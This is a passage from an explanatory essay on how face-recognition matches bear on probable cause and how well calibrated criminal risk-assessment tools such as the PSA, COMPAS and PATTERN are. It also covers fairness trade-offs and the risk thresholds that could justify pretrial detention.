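In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Ohio reversed that order without deciding whether a match can supply probable cause. Under federal law, a defendant must show that an officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the statement and asks whether the rest of the application establishes probable cause. The trial judge had made no finding on either point, so the appeals court sent the case back. By April 2026 the state was again appealing the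 exclusion of the evidence.

The ACLU argues that a judge who had known about the search would have seen that police lacked probable cause. That is doubtful if Tolbert was on parole at the apartment, which his lawyers disputed. Clearview searches pictures from all over the world, and a stranger it matched by mistake would almost never live in the building detectives were already watching. This would be very unlikely even if they checked the addresses of all eight candidates. A full account of the search might therefore have made the warrant application stronger.

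But the match could show only that Tolbert was the man in the shop. Detectives relied on clothing, build and walk to connect that man with the shooting. If they were 70% sure that the man in the shop was the gunman and 95% sure that he was Tolbert, the chance that Tolbert was the gunman was about 67%. A more accurate face search would improve only the 95% figure.

### Only a lead

Many police departments have a rule that a match is only an investigative lead. The report in Tolbert's case included instructions for investigators to verify the identification independently and not to make an arrest based solely on the result. Florence had a similar policy when Kilmer arrested Osorio. An officer who breaks department policy does not automatically violate the Constitution, so it matters that Meredith's ruling treats something close to the lead-only rule as constitutional law. A committee in New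 Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

If the rule that a match alone is not probable cause were based only on probability, it should depend on the image and the database. A sharp picture matched against fifty employees with keys to a building is much better evidence than a blurred one matched against the internet, yet the rule as usually worded covers both. It is also stricter than the way courts treat a certified dog's alert, which can justify a police search by itself.

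A better defence of the rule is that police can usually check a hit with little time or effort before acting on it. Kaplan's formula leaves out this option because it compares acting now with not acting at all. In the earlier example, 475 of 1,000 lone hits are right, so arresting everyone at once would put 525 innocent people in custody. If a day spent checking phone and work records cleared nine in ten of the innocent people and none of the culprits, police would arrest about 53 innocent people and all 475 culprits, and 90% of the arrests would be right. Waiting therefore makes sense even if 47.5% would satisfy probable cause. It makes less sense when a gunman is still shooting, but a flat rule makes no exception for such emergencies.

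The rule also concerns who must evaluate an officer's inferences. Ohio's highest court held in *State v. Castagnola* (2015) that the judge who issues a warrant must have a chance to test any significant inference an officer draws. The phrase "received an identification" conceals such an inference from the judge. The requirement would apply even if the software were never wrong, because a judge cannot know how good a match is without being told there was one.

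One common form of the rule works against that purpose. The report in Tolbert's case prohibited any use of the results in a court filing. An officer who obeys has to leave out the evidence that led him to the suspect or describe it as something else. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation of more than 1,000 cases in 15 states, which found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Requiring officers to disclose and corroborate every match would protect suspects better.

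Much more accurate software would change the answer for some arrests. If it wrongly matched only one pair in 100 million, a search of the million faces would produce 0.01 false hits on average, and 98% of hits would be right. When the picture shows the crime itself, such as a man handing over a forged cheque, it would be hard to explain why a match is not probable cause when an alert from a dog with a 59.5% hit rate is. The sensitivity test doesn't justify the distinction, because the software would probably have matched someone else if someone else had been at the counter.

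However, the 98% would have to hold for the person under arrest. If false matches were 100 times as common for people of his race, sex or age, the expected number of false hits would return to 1 and the hit rate to 32%. To prevent this, a model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group in NIST's tests, but it lets each department set the percentage. Whatever percentage a department chose, a judge would still need to know how many faces the software had searched.

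## How well calibrated are the risk tools in use?

Face recognition concerns past crimes, but courts and prisons also use tools that forecast whether a person will be arrested, commit violence or miss a court date after release. Most of these tools do not give a probability, so researchers cannot check their calibration directly.

| Tool | Outcome it predicts | Period | People it scores | Output |
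|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA) | Missed court date; new arrest; new violent arrest | Until the case ends | US defendants awaiting trial | Two scores from 1 to 6 and a violence flag |
| COMPAS | New arrest or charge | Two years | US defendants and convicted offenders | A score from 1 to 10 |
| PATTERN | New arrest or return to federal custody; new violent arrest | Three years | US federal prisoners | One of four risk bands |
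| Static-99R | New charge or conviction for a sexual offence | Usually five years | Men convicted of a sexual offence | A score from −3 to 12, with published rates |
| OxRec | New violent conviction | One or two years | People leaving prison in Europe | A probability |

In *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon, Lovins and Magnuson (2026) explain that the tool predicts patterns among groups, not the actual probability that one person will miss court or be arrested. Researchers who study such tools often use "calibration" in a second sense, to mean only that a given score goes with the same observed rate in every group. RTI's *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the PSA* (2023), on Pierce County, Washington, has a chapter called "Calibration: Equal Rates Across Groups". A tool can pass that test even if nobody knows what rate a score stands for. If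 26% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants with a score of 6 are arrested again, the tool passes, even if a judge takes the 6 to mean 60%.

### The Public Safety Assessment

The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charge and record, so officials can complete it without an interview. A pending charge, for example, adds three points to the total for new arrests, and a total of nine or more becomes a score of 6. *The Public Safety Assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2018) tested the tool on 164,597 cases from Kentucky, the first place to use it. All the defendants entered jail between July 2013 and December 2014 and were released before trial. The rate of new arrests was 10.6% overall and rose from 3.9% at a score of 1 to 26.3% at a score of 6. The table gives the rates by race. The tool scores the risk of a violent arrest on a separate six-point scale, which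 it reduces to the flag.

| Score | New arrest, Black defendants | New arrest, white defendants | New violent arrest, Black defendants | New violent arrest, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 26.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

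Black and white defendants have similar rates of new arrests, though the rates are slightly higher for white defendants. For violent arrests, Black defendants have higher rates at every score, and about double the rate at the lowest two. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no significant difference by race for violent crime. That conclusion comes from a regression that tests whether an extra point on the scale has a different effect in each group. Such a test can miss a gap that stays steady across scores. Any single probability attached to a score would still be wrong for at least one group.

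Men and women with the same score had similar rates of new arrest, but at a violence score of 3, 1.5% of men and 0.7% of women were arrested for a violent offense. On the scale for missed court dates, 11.4% of Black defendants and 6.7% of white defendants with the lowest score failed to appear. This gap had closed by a score of 4.

Kentucky's rates also differ from those in the national data used to develop and validate the tool. In that data, an average of 8% of flagged defendants and 2% of the others had a new violent arrest, according to the Center for Effective Public Policy (2025). In Kentucky, the figures were 3.0% and 1.0%. A Kentucky judge who relied on the national average would have overestimated a flagged defendant's risk by a factor of almost three.

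In New Mexico the error would be in the opposite direction. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) covers 10,872 felony cases from two of the state's judicial districts.

| Outcome | Score | Kentucky | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | Lowest | 7.5% | 10% |
| Missed court date | Highest | 32.1% | 51.5% |
| New crime | Lowest | 3.9% | 8% |
| New crime | Highest | 26.3% | About 40% |

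The tool ranks defendants sensibly in both states, but the same score corresponds to very different probabilities in each. Some of the difference arises because the New Mexico study included only felonies and counted new charges as well as new arrests. That study could not test calibration by race because the records lacked race for 64.6% of the people in the wider statewide sample.

Calibration also depends on how long cases last, because the PSA's forecast has no fixed period. If 10% of defendants with a given score are arrested again within three months and the risk stays constant, about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) will be arrested again within a year. A court backlog can therefore raise the probability of rearrest for a given score even if defendants are no more dangerous than before.

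When Multnomah County adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in 2023, officials withheld its violence flag from judges because other places had found that it exaggerated the risk. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) examined 22,387 felony cases in the New Mexico county and found that the flag performed poorly for Black defendants. The PSA's other two scales performed about equally well across racial groups. A study of Fulton County, Georgia, summarised by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, found no evidence that people of colour received scores that overstated their actual outcome rates.

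### PATTERN and its four bands

US federal prisons use PATTERN to help decide how quickly prisoners can earn credit towards leaving prison early. Eligible prisoners receive up to ten days of credit for every thirty days they take part in programmes. Those in the two lowest risk bands for both general and violent reoffending can earn five days more. The score depends on age, criminal record, conduct in prison and completed programmes, with separate scales for men and women.

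The latest official test is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The GAO's *Federal Prisons*, an audit for Congress published in January 2026, confirms that there was no newer one. The test covers 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019, before the tool was in use, so the researchers calculated each person's score from old records. The table shows what happened within three years.

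| Band | Men, new arrest or return | Women, new arrest or return | Men, violent arrest | Women, violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.6% | 7.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Low | 31.4% | 33.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% |
| Medium | 58.9% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 17.1% |
| High | 77.5% | 69.7% | 38.7% | 21.4% |

The three-year AUCs, between 0.745 and 0.776, are well above the PSA's AUC of about 0.65 in Kentucky. The rates rise with each risk band, which is evidence that the tool distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people. They can't be used to test whether the tool is calibrated in the strict sense, because nobody specified in advance what rate "medium" or "high" should mean.

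People in the same band can also have very different risks. The high band on the men's general scale runs from 55 points to 109. In the National Institute of Justice's regression, each extra point raises the odds of a new arrest or return by about 5%, so the odds at the top of the band are more than ten times those at the bottom. If a man with 55 points had a 65% chance, a man with 109 would have about a 95% chance. A court that applied a threshold of 0.75 could not tell from the word "high" which man was above it.

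The differences by race are larger than in Kentucky. The next table covers men on the general scale and combines the two higher bands into one group and the two lower bands into another. The false positive rate is the share, of the men with no new arrest or return, that the tool had placed in the higher group.

| Men | New arrest or return, higher group | New arrest or return, lower group | False positive rate |
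|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72% | 26% | 19% |
| Black | 66% | 28% | 41% |
| Hispanic | 66% | 27% | 23% |
| Native American | 83% | 53% | 41% |
| Asian | 67% | 14% | 12% |

More than half of the Native American men in the lower group returned to prison or were arrested again, a higher rate than a prison governor would expect from the label. Compared with white men at the same score, the rate was on average 12.5 percentage points higher for Native American men, but 6.6 points lower for Black men, 4.3 points lower for Hispanic men and 9.3 points lower for Asian men. The gap for Black women was 7.9 points and had grown by a point in a year.

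The violence scale errs in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense. So officials could not fix the tool by taking a few points off every Black prisoner's scores, even if the law allowed it.

### Two tools with published probabilities

To score a man on Static-99R, an evaluator adds up ten facts, such as his age at release and whether he has offended against strangers. The tool's developers publish the reoffending rate they expect for each score, and *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?* (Karl Hanson and colleagues, 2016) gives the current rates. For a score of 5, the expected five-year rate is about 15% among men who resemble convicted men in general, and about 21% among men who resemble those officials had already singled out as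 high-risk. An evaluator who has scored a man correctly must still choose one of these groups, as Shonubi's sentencing judge had to choose between classes of smugglers.

Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2017) tested the tool on 34,687 men in Texas. The developers' rates for ordinary samples overestimated the risk there, and the researchers calculated local rates. In California, Seung Lee and Hanson (2017) found that the tool predicted about equally well for white, Black and Hispanic men. The tool is only for men, so its calibration can't be compared by sex. All these studies are nine or ten years old, and many of the men on whom the published rates are based left prison decades ago.

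OxRec comes closest to the kind of score a legal threshold needs. Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist at Oxford, and colleagues built it from the records of 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons and tested it on another 10,226. In 2016 they reported good calibration and a c-index (a version of the AUC for outcomes that unfold over time) of 0.74. Sweden does not record people's race, so they could not compare racial groups.

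The researchers later tested OxRec on 9,072 people released from Dutch prisons, 16% of whom reoffended violently within two years. They reported in 2019 that the c-index had fallen only to 0.68, but that the predicted probabilities no longer matched the observed reoffending rates and had to be recalibrated. An agency that checked only the c-index could have missed the need to recalibrate.

### Studies that report only discrimination

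Most researchers do not make the check that exposed the problem in the Netherlands. Fazel and colleagues reviewed 36 validation studies of eleven sentencing tools in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022). Most of the studies reported only the AUC, without calibration or the rates of false positives and false negatives. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

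The law does little to encourage better tests. California requires agencies to validate their pretrial tools. The definition of validation quoted by Sacramento County Probation (2022) covers accuracy, reliability and bias by sex, race or ethnicity, but does not mention calibration. Los Angeles County (2021) used the AUC in its validation under that law.

Researchers sometimes also treat discrimination, meaning how well a tool ranks people by risk, as evidence of calibration. Severson and colleagues describe an earlier study of Bernalillo County, which found similar predictive accuracy across racial and gender groups, as "suggesting reasonable calibration". Similar AUCs cannot establish calibration, because doubling every score in one group would leave that group's AUC unchanged.

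### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about a risk tool concerned two ways of counting the mistakes made by COMPAS, which is owned by Northpointe, now called Equivant. A COMPAS score of 7 places a person in the seventh tenth of a comparison group, counting from the least risky, so the number is a rank and not a probability. *Pretrial Assessments*, from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), quotes a complaint by DeMichele and colleagues that the company refuses to share the tool's factors, weights and detailed validations.

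For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending and checked who was charged with new crimes within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
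| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Hit rate | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the second and third rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have scored 5 or more. Northpointe replied with the last row, where a score of 5 or more was right about equally often for both groups, so a judge had no reason to interpret it differently by race. The match could be even closer at a single score. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues reported in the *Washington Post* that 60% of white and 61% of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended.

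ProPublica asked how the tool had labelled people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe asked whether people with a given label went on to reoffend. Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, point out that officials know only the forecast when they decide, so they care more about the second question, and that using the answer to the first in its place resembles the prosecutor's fallacy. Still, a man jailed for months because of a wrong score can reasonably ask how often that happens to people like him.

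COMPAS was less well calibrated by sex. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) explains that women usually reoffend less than men with similar records, so a tool that ignores sex will overstate women's risk. In the Broward data, fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

The data also contained an error that affects calibration far more than it affects the dispute. The economist Matias Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that the journalists had kept people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had reoffended. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36% to 45%. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, since the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did. But if those rates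 stay fixed, correcting the base rate lowers the share of people flagged as likely to reoffend who did so from 61% to about 52%. Anyone who used the published data to attach probabilities to COMPAS scores would have set them too high.

### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Suppose a tool gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.2, and officials flag everyone who scores 0.6. It scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and its scores are perfectly calibrated in both.

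| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 0.6 | 750, of whom 450 reoffend | 250, of whom 150 reoffend |
| People with a score of 0.2 | 250, of whom 50 reoffend | 750, of whom 150 reoffend |
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A. A developer could instead give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 30%. The tool would then flag 350 reoffenders and 100 others in group A, and 210 reoffenders and 140 others in group B. The hit rate would be 78% in group A and 60% in group B, so a judge would have to interpret the same flag differently for each group.

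Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that no choice of numbers avoids this. If p is a group's base rate and h is the hit rate, then

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × (1 − false negative rate).

If two groups have the same hit rate and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. The only exceptions are a tool whose flags are always right, which makes (1 − h) zero, and a tool that catches no reoffenders.

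Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan reached a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), which applies to the scores themselves and needs no threshold. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who do not reoffend, and y the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average over the whole group must equal the base rate:

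(1 − p)x + py = p.

Rearranging gives x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1.

Groups sometimes have equal base rates. In Kentucky, 14.8% of both men and women missed a court date. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) used this unusual equality to test the PSA in *Where's the Bias* and found no evidence of bias by sex.

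A legal standard read as a probability threshold requires equally strong evidence against everyone. The theorems imply that such a threshold will usually produce unequal false positive rates in groups with different base rates. A court that insisted on equal false positive rates would have to act against some people on a lower probability than it required for others.

But an agency can't attribute every gap in false positive rates to different base rates. PATTERN's false positive rate was 41% for Black men and 19% for white men. Half of the Black men reoffended, and the tool missed 23% of them. With those figures unchanged, Chouldechova's formula gives a false positive rate of 30% for Black men if the higher-risk label is correct 72% of the time, as it was for white men, instead of 66%. The 11-point difference from the actual rate reflects labels that were less reliable for Black men, which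 a better tool could correct.

A calibrated tool can still be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to a minority, so it scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If all racial groups within a neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated for each race, but the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in poor areas. Multicalibration would expose the omission only if the developer also checked groups defined by income or credit history.

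### Arrests stand in for crimes

A judge deciding on detention must assess danger, but the American tools mostly predict arrests. Suppose that 30% of the people released in each of two districts commit a new offence, and that police catch 60% of the offenders in one district and 30% in the other. A tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will give scores of 0.18 and 0.09. Both scores underestimate offending, and they differ even though people in the two districts offend at the same rate. Arrests of innocent people bias the scores upward.

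Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, a problem Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias. It is worst for minor offences such as drug use, where police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same conduct. Researchers consider arrests for violence less prone to it. When arrests are the measure, PATTERN already overstates Black men's general risk relative to white men's by 6.6 points. If police also arrest Black men more readily for the same behaviour, the tool overstates their relative risk of offending by more than that.

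In 2023 the federal prison service began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on new convictions. The GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too soon to know whether this would succeed. Counting convictions would exclude many mistaken arrests but also miss more real offences, since many crimes that lead to an arrest never lead to a conviction. OxRec, which predicts convictions, already has that limitation. PATTERN's general measure also counts any return to federal custody, and a person can be sent back for breaking the conditions of release without committing a crime.

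### Nobody sees what detained people would have done

Researchers can test a pretrial tool only on defendants whom judges released. In Kentucky, 31.5% of defendants stayed in jail, so nobody knows whether they would have been arrested again. Among released defendants with a score of 6, 26.3% were arrested again. Suppose judges released 600 of every 1,000 people with that score and held the 400 who looked most dangerous, perhaps because of threats the tool doesn't count. If half of those 400 would have been arrested if released, the rate for all 1,000 would be about 36%. The 26.3% figure would then be accurate for people like those released, but too low for the defendants a judge is most likely to consider detaining.

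Release conditions distort the rates further. In Multnomah County, PSA scores determine how closely officials recommend monitoring a released defendant, from no contact to weekly telephone calls and possibly a monthly meeting. If the monitoring works, high-scoring defendants will commit fewer crimes, and the tool will appear to have overestimated their risk. If a county then relaxed monitoring because the observed rates were low, the rates could rise again.

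Missing outcomes are less of a problem for prison tools, because most prisoners are eventually released whatever their score. For pretrial tools, researchers can recover part of the missing information where courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have held, and their outcomes indicate how similar defendants held by strict judges would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach on New York City cases in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). It cannot help with defendants whom even the most lenient judge would keep in jail.

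## Does a high-risk label meet the standard of proof for detention?

The law must define how much risk justifies detaining a defendant as dangerous and how sure a judge must be that the defendant poses that risk. The federal Bail Reform Act requires clear and convincing evidence that no condition of release will "reasonably assure" the safety of other people and the community, but it does not specify what probability of harm is too high. Law professor Sandra Mayson found in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) that no American statute on preventive restraint gives a number.

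### Two readings of an 11% risk

Suppose a tool flags a defendant as high risk for violence. Courts released 5,000 earlier defendants with the same flag, and police arrested 550 of them for a violent crime before trial. The defendant's risk is about 11%, with a 95% interval of only about 10% to 12%.

If the Act requires clear and convincing evidence that he will commit a violent crime, he should go free. Surveyed judges equate clear and convincing evidence with a probability of about 75%, and an 11% risk falls far short. But the Act may instead require clear and convincing evidence that his risk is high enough to justify detention. If the law set the required risk at 10%, the judge could be about 99% sure that the rate for this group exceeds it, which would satisfy even the criminal standard. If the law set it at 30%, he would go free no matter how good the data were.

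Reading the Act as a rule about risk fits its wording better, because "reasonably assure" describes a tolerable level of danger rather than a prediction that something will happen. In 1978, John Monahan and David Wexler had already distinguished the required level of risk from the standard of proof, citing commitment laws that state both. One required a court to find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm.

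Scholars disagree about what such a finding means, as Jellema (2025) explains in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*. Monahan and Wexler think the court must be sure of the facts, such as age and criminal record, that place the person in a risk group. Fredrick Vars asks how sure the court can be of the risk itself. He calculated that one instrument had to predict a risk of at least 65% before a court could be 90% confident that the true risk was above 50%. Christopher Slobogin has multiplied the certainty by the risk, so 90% certainty of a 51% risk requires a group in which about 45% offend. The same legal standard therefore requires a predicted risk of 65% or 45%, depending on the scholar. Multiplying also treats 51% certainty of a 90% risk as equivalent to 90% certainty of a 51% risk, which defeats the purpose of separating certainty from risk.

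Slobogin himself once called the two-part test a possible "sleight of hand". A law that requires clear and convincing evidence sounds as if the state must nearly prove that the person will offend, when a well-documented 10% risk might be enough. The objection is fair, but it applies only when the law leaves the required risk unstated. In his 2025 essay, Slobogin asks courts to set the required risk if legislators have not.

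### The likelihood ratio wall

Whether a flag can reach the required risk depends heavily on how rare the outcome is. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how informative a flag must be to achieve a given hit rate. Let π be the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flag is right are the likelihood ratio multiplied by π / (1 − π). For a hit rate of at least α, those odds must be at least α / (1 − α), so

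likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π.

The bound is Bayes' theorem rearranged, so it applies to any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. It is a serious obstacle because pretrial violence is rare. In most American jurisdictions, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At a base rate of 3%, the last factor in the formula is 97/3, or about 32. A hit rate of 50% therefore requires a likelihood ratio of about 32, and a hit rate of 75% requires 97.

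| Base rate | Likelihood ratio for a 50% hit rate | Likelihood ratio for a 75% hit rate | Hit rate if the likelihood ratio is 4 | People detained per offence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 147 | 8% | 13 |
| 3% | 32 | 97 | 11% | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 57 | 17% | 6 |
| 10% | 9 | 27 | 31% | 3 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have likelihood ratios of roughly 2 to 6. In the Florida data that ProPublica published, COMPAS gave its high-risk label for violence to 39.6% of those who went on to be violent and 9.2% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. The likelihood ratio of the Public Safety Assessment's violence flag is below about 3 in Kentucky and below about 4.3 in the national data. These upper limits are the odds of violence among flagged people divided by the odds among everyone else, which is always higher than a useful flag's likelihood ratio.

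The last column of the table shows what Pollanen calls the number needed to detain, which is 1 divided by the hit rate. At a hit rate of 11%, courts would detain nine people to prevent one violent offence, and eight of the nine would not have committed one. This calculation assumes that only detention can prevent the offence, but courts also consider conditions of release under the Bail Reform Act. If electronic monitoring would cut the risk from 11% to 4%, detention would prevent only seven more offences per 100 people than monitoring would, and the number needed to detain would rise to about 14.

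A developer could raise a flag's likelihood ratio by counting only the highest scores as high risk, but with present tools almost nobody would then be flagged. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending. If the scores of violent and non-violent people followed two bell curves of equal width with that AUC, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 32 would catch about one in a million of the people who went on to be violent. At an AUC of 0.80, the top of the range that Slobogin reports for risk assessment methods, it would catch about 2% of them.

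### What recalibration cannot fix

Developers normally recalibrate a tool that overstates risk, but this does not raise the proportion of flagged defendants who will commit a violent offence. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 defendants will commit one. The tool flags 12 of them and 97 of the other 970, for a likelihood ratio of 4. It gives everyone it flags a 0.60 probability of violence, although only 12 of the 109 (11%) will be violent. Recalibration corrects the probability to 0.11, which may well change the judge's decision, but the tool still flags the same 109 people.

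Pollanen proves that if recalibration keeps people in the same order, it cannot change a flag's likelihood ratio, because a threshold at the matching point selects the same people. The proof does not cover multicalibration, which corrects some groups more than others and can therefore reorder people. Multicalibration can improve a flag, but only if the data contain information that the original score did not use.

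### How heavier policing lowers the ceiling

Many risk tools count entries in a person's record, such as arrests and pending charges. Police who patrol one neighbourhood more heavily will create more of these entries there, including for people who will never be violent. Pollanen models the effect with two groups that have the same 3% rate of violence. The tool checks ten risk markers and flags anyone with enough of them. People who will be violent have the same markers in both groups. Among people who will not be violent, each marker appears in 15% of those in the less-policed group and 35% of those in the more-policed one.

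| | Less-policed group | More-policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Violent people flagged | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Non-violent people flagged | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Hit rate | 64% | 11% |

A modest difference between the groups in each marker becomes a large difference in false flags, because the tool adds the markers up. In the model, the gap between the groups' false positive rates grows exponentially with the number of markers. Changing the threshold doesn't remove the disadvantage, because wherever it is set, more non-violent people exceed it in the heavily policed group than in the other group.

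The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size depends on the assumptions. In the example, the tool's likelihood ratio for the less-policed group is 56.7, about ten times that of real tools. Heavier policing would probably also add markers for people who will be violent, which would help the tool find them. When Pollanen raised the markers' frequency among those people by a tenth, the hit rate in the less-policed group fell from about six times the other group's to about five times.

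Real data from the COMPAS records support the model only weakly. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many risk factors as white defendants on average and 2.9 times the false positive rate for violence. The model predicts this pattern, but Chouldechova's formula also predicts it for any two groups with different base rates, even if the police treat them identically.

### How much of the wall is solid?

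Pollanen's direct estimate of the likelihood ratio comes from one public dataset covering a single Florida county. In that dataset, 17.3% of people counted as violent reoffenders, far above the usual pretrial rate, because the data used a broader definition of violent reoffending and a longer period. Of the people labeled high-risk, 47% counted as violent reoffenders. Pollanen applies the same likelihood ratio to a 3% base rate and gets 12%. This assumes that the tool separates people equally well when the outcome is a violent felony before trial, which nobody has tested on these records.

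The 50% mark in the table is also an analogy. Pollanen chose it because readers understand "more likely than not", and does not argue that detention law requires it. A flag below 50% fails a legal test only if the law requires that much risk.

A more serious problem is that the base rates come only from released defendants, and the rate among all defendants is probably higher. A higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio that a tool needs, so the analysis probably overstates that ratio and is not conservative, contrary to what Pollanen says. A better defense of the analysis is that even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, a 50% hit rate would still require a ratio of about 16. One study of randomly assigned judges also found that releasing defendants on the borderline of detention raised violent crime by only about half a percentage point.

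Pollanen also argues that if detained defendants really are much more dangerous, judges can already identify them without software, and if they are not, the low base rate applies and most flags are wrong. But a judge can combine a flag with other evidence. Suppose a flagged defendant with an 11% risk has also sent his former partner a detailed threat. If such threats are eight times as common among people who go on to be violent as among those who don't, regardless of their risk score, the probability rises to about 50%. Evidence that was 24 times as common would raise it to 75%. The base-rate argument is therefore strong against detaining someone because of the label alone, but much weaker against detaining anyone as dangerous.

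### How much risk is enough?

Mayson asks what risk would justify detaining someone not accused of a crime. She imagines a state that checks the records of everyone who visits a motor vehicle office and jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, yet a Florida tool classed defendants with that chance of arrest as high risk. She finds no clear constitutional, moral or practical reason to treat a defendant differently from an equally dangerous person who hasn't been charged. The charge against a defendant is unproved and usually unrelated to the predicted crime.

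Detaining a defendant costs slightly less than detaining a stranger because police have already arrested him, but Mayson uses an example to show that this matters little. In the example, detaining ten strangers costs $412,000 and detaining ten defendants costs $403,000, while an aggravated assault costs society about $120,000. Detention pays for itself if each stranger has at least a 34.4% chance of committing an assault, or each defendant at least a 33.6% chance.

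She does not offer 34% as the right threshold, and it depends heavily on the estimated cost of an assault. The estimates she cites run from about $15,000 to $161,000. The highest lowers the threshold to about 26%. At the lowest, detaining the ten strangers would cost more than it saved even if every one of them were certain to commit an assault. She proposes that detention require at least a "substantial" likelihood of serious violence within six months, and notes that this could mean 5%, 30% or 60%. Ideally, legislators would set the probability by statute. Failing that, she would have each judge who finds a substantial risk state the probability, so that people could argue about it.

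Dollar figures also rest on an unstated choice about whose losses count. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), asked people to imagine being both the prisoner and the victim, and to compare the two experiences directly. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The answers were similar across race, sex and class, and among people who had been jailed or been victims of crime.

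On those answers, jailing someone for a month is justified only if it prevents at least one serious assault, so the person would have to be practically certain to commit one. In the highest risk group of one widely used tool, 2.5% of people were arrested for a violent offence within a month. Courts would have to jail forty of them for a month each to prevent one offence. The number needed to detain doesn't include how long each person is held. If courts held Pollanen's nine people for six months each, it would take 54 months of jail time to prevent one offence.

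The required risk therefore depends on the length of detention. Pollanen describes the threshold in this work as substantially higher than 50%, but that is true only of long detentions. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, the same two scholars accept that a 50% chance of a serious assault within two weeks might justify two weeks in jail. Two such detentions would total one month and prevent one assault on average, so the harms balance. The required risk also depends on the crime. If a murder were fifty times as bad as a serious assault, a 2% chance of murder within a month would justify a month in jail, although such a rare outcome would be even harder for a tool to predict.

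Many people would object to weighing harm to the prisoner and the victim equally, because the prisoner is probably guilty of something. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that this intuition is strong, but they cannot reconcile it with the presumption of innocence. The state says that pretrial detention is not a punishment, so it can hardly discount the harm because the prisoner deserves it. This is a good answer to courts that claim to weigh safety against liberty, but not to critics who reject the weighing altogether and think that no probability can justify jailing a responsible adult for a crime he has not committed.

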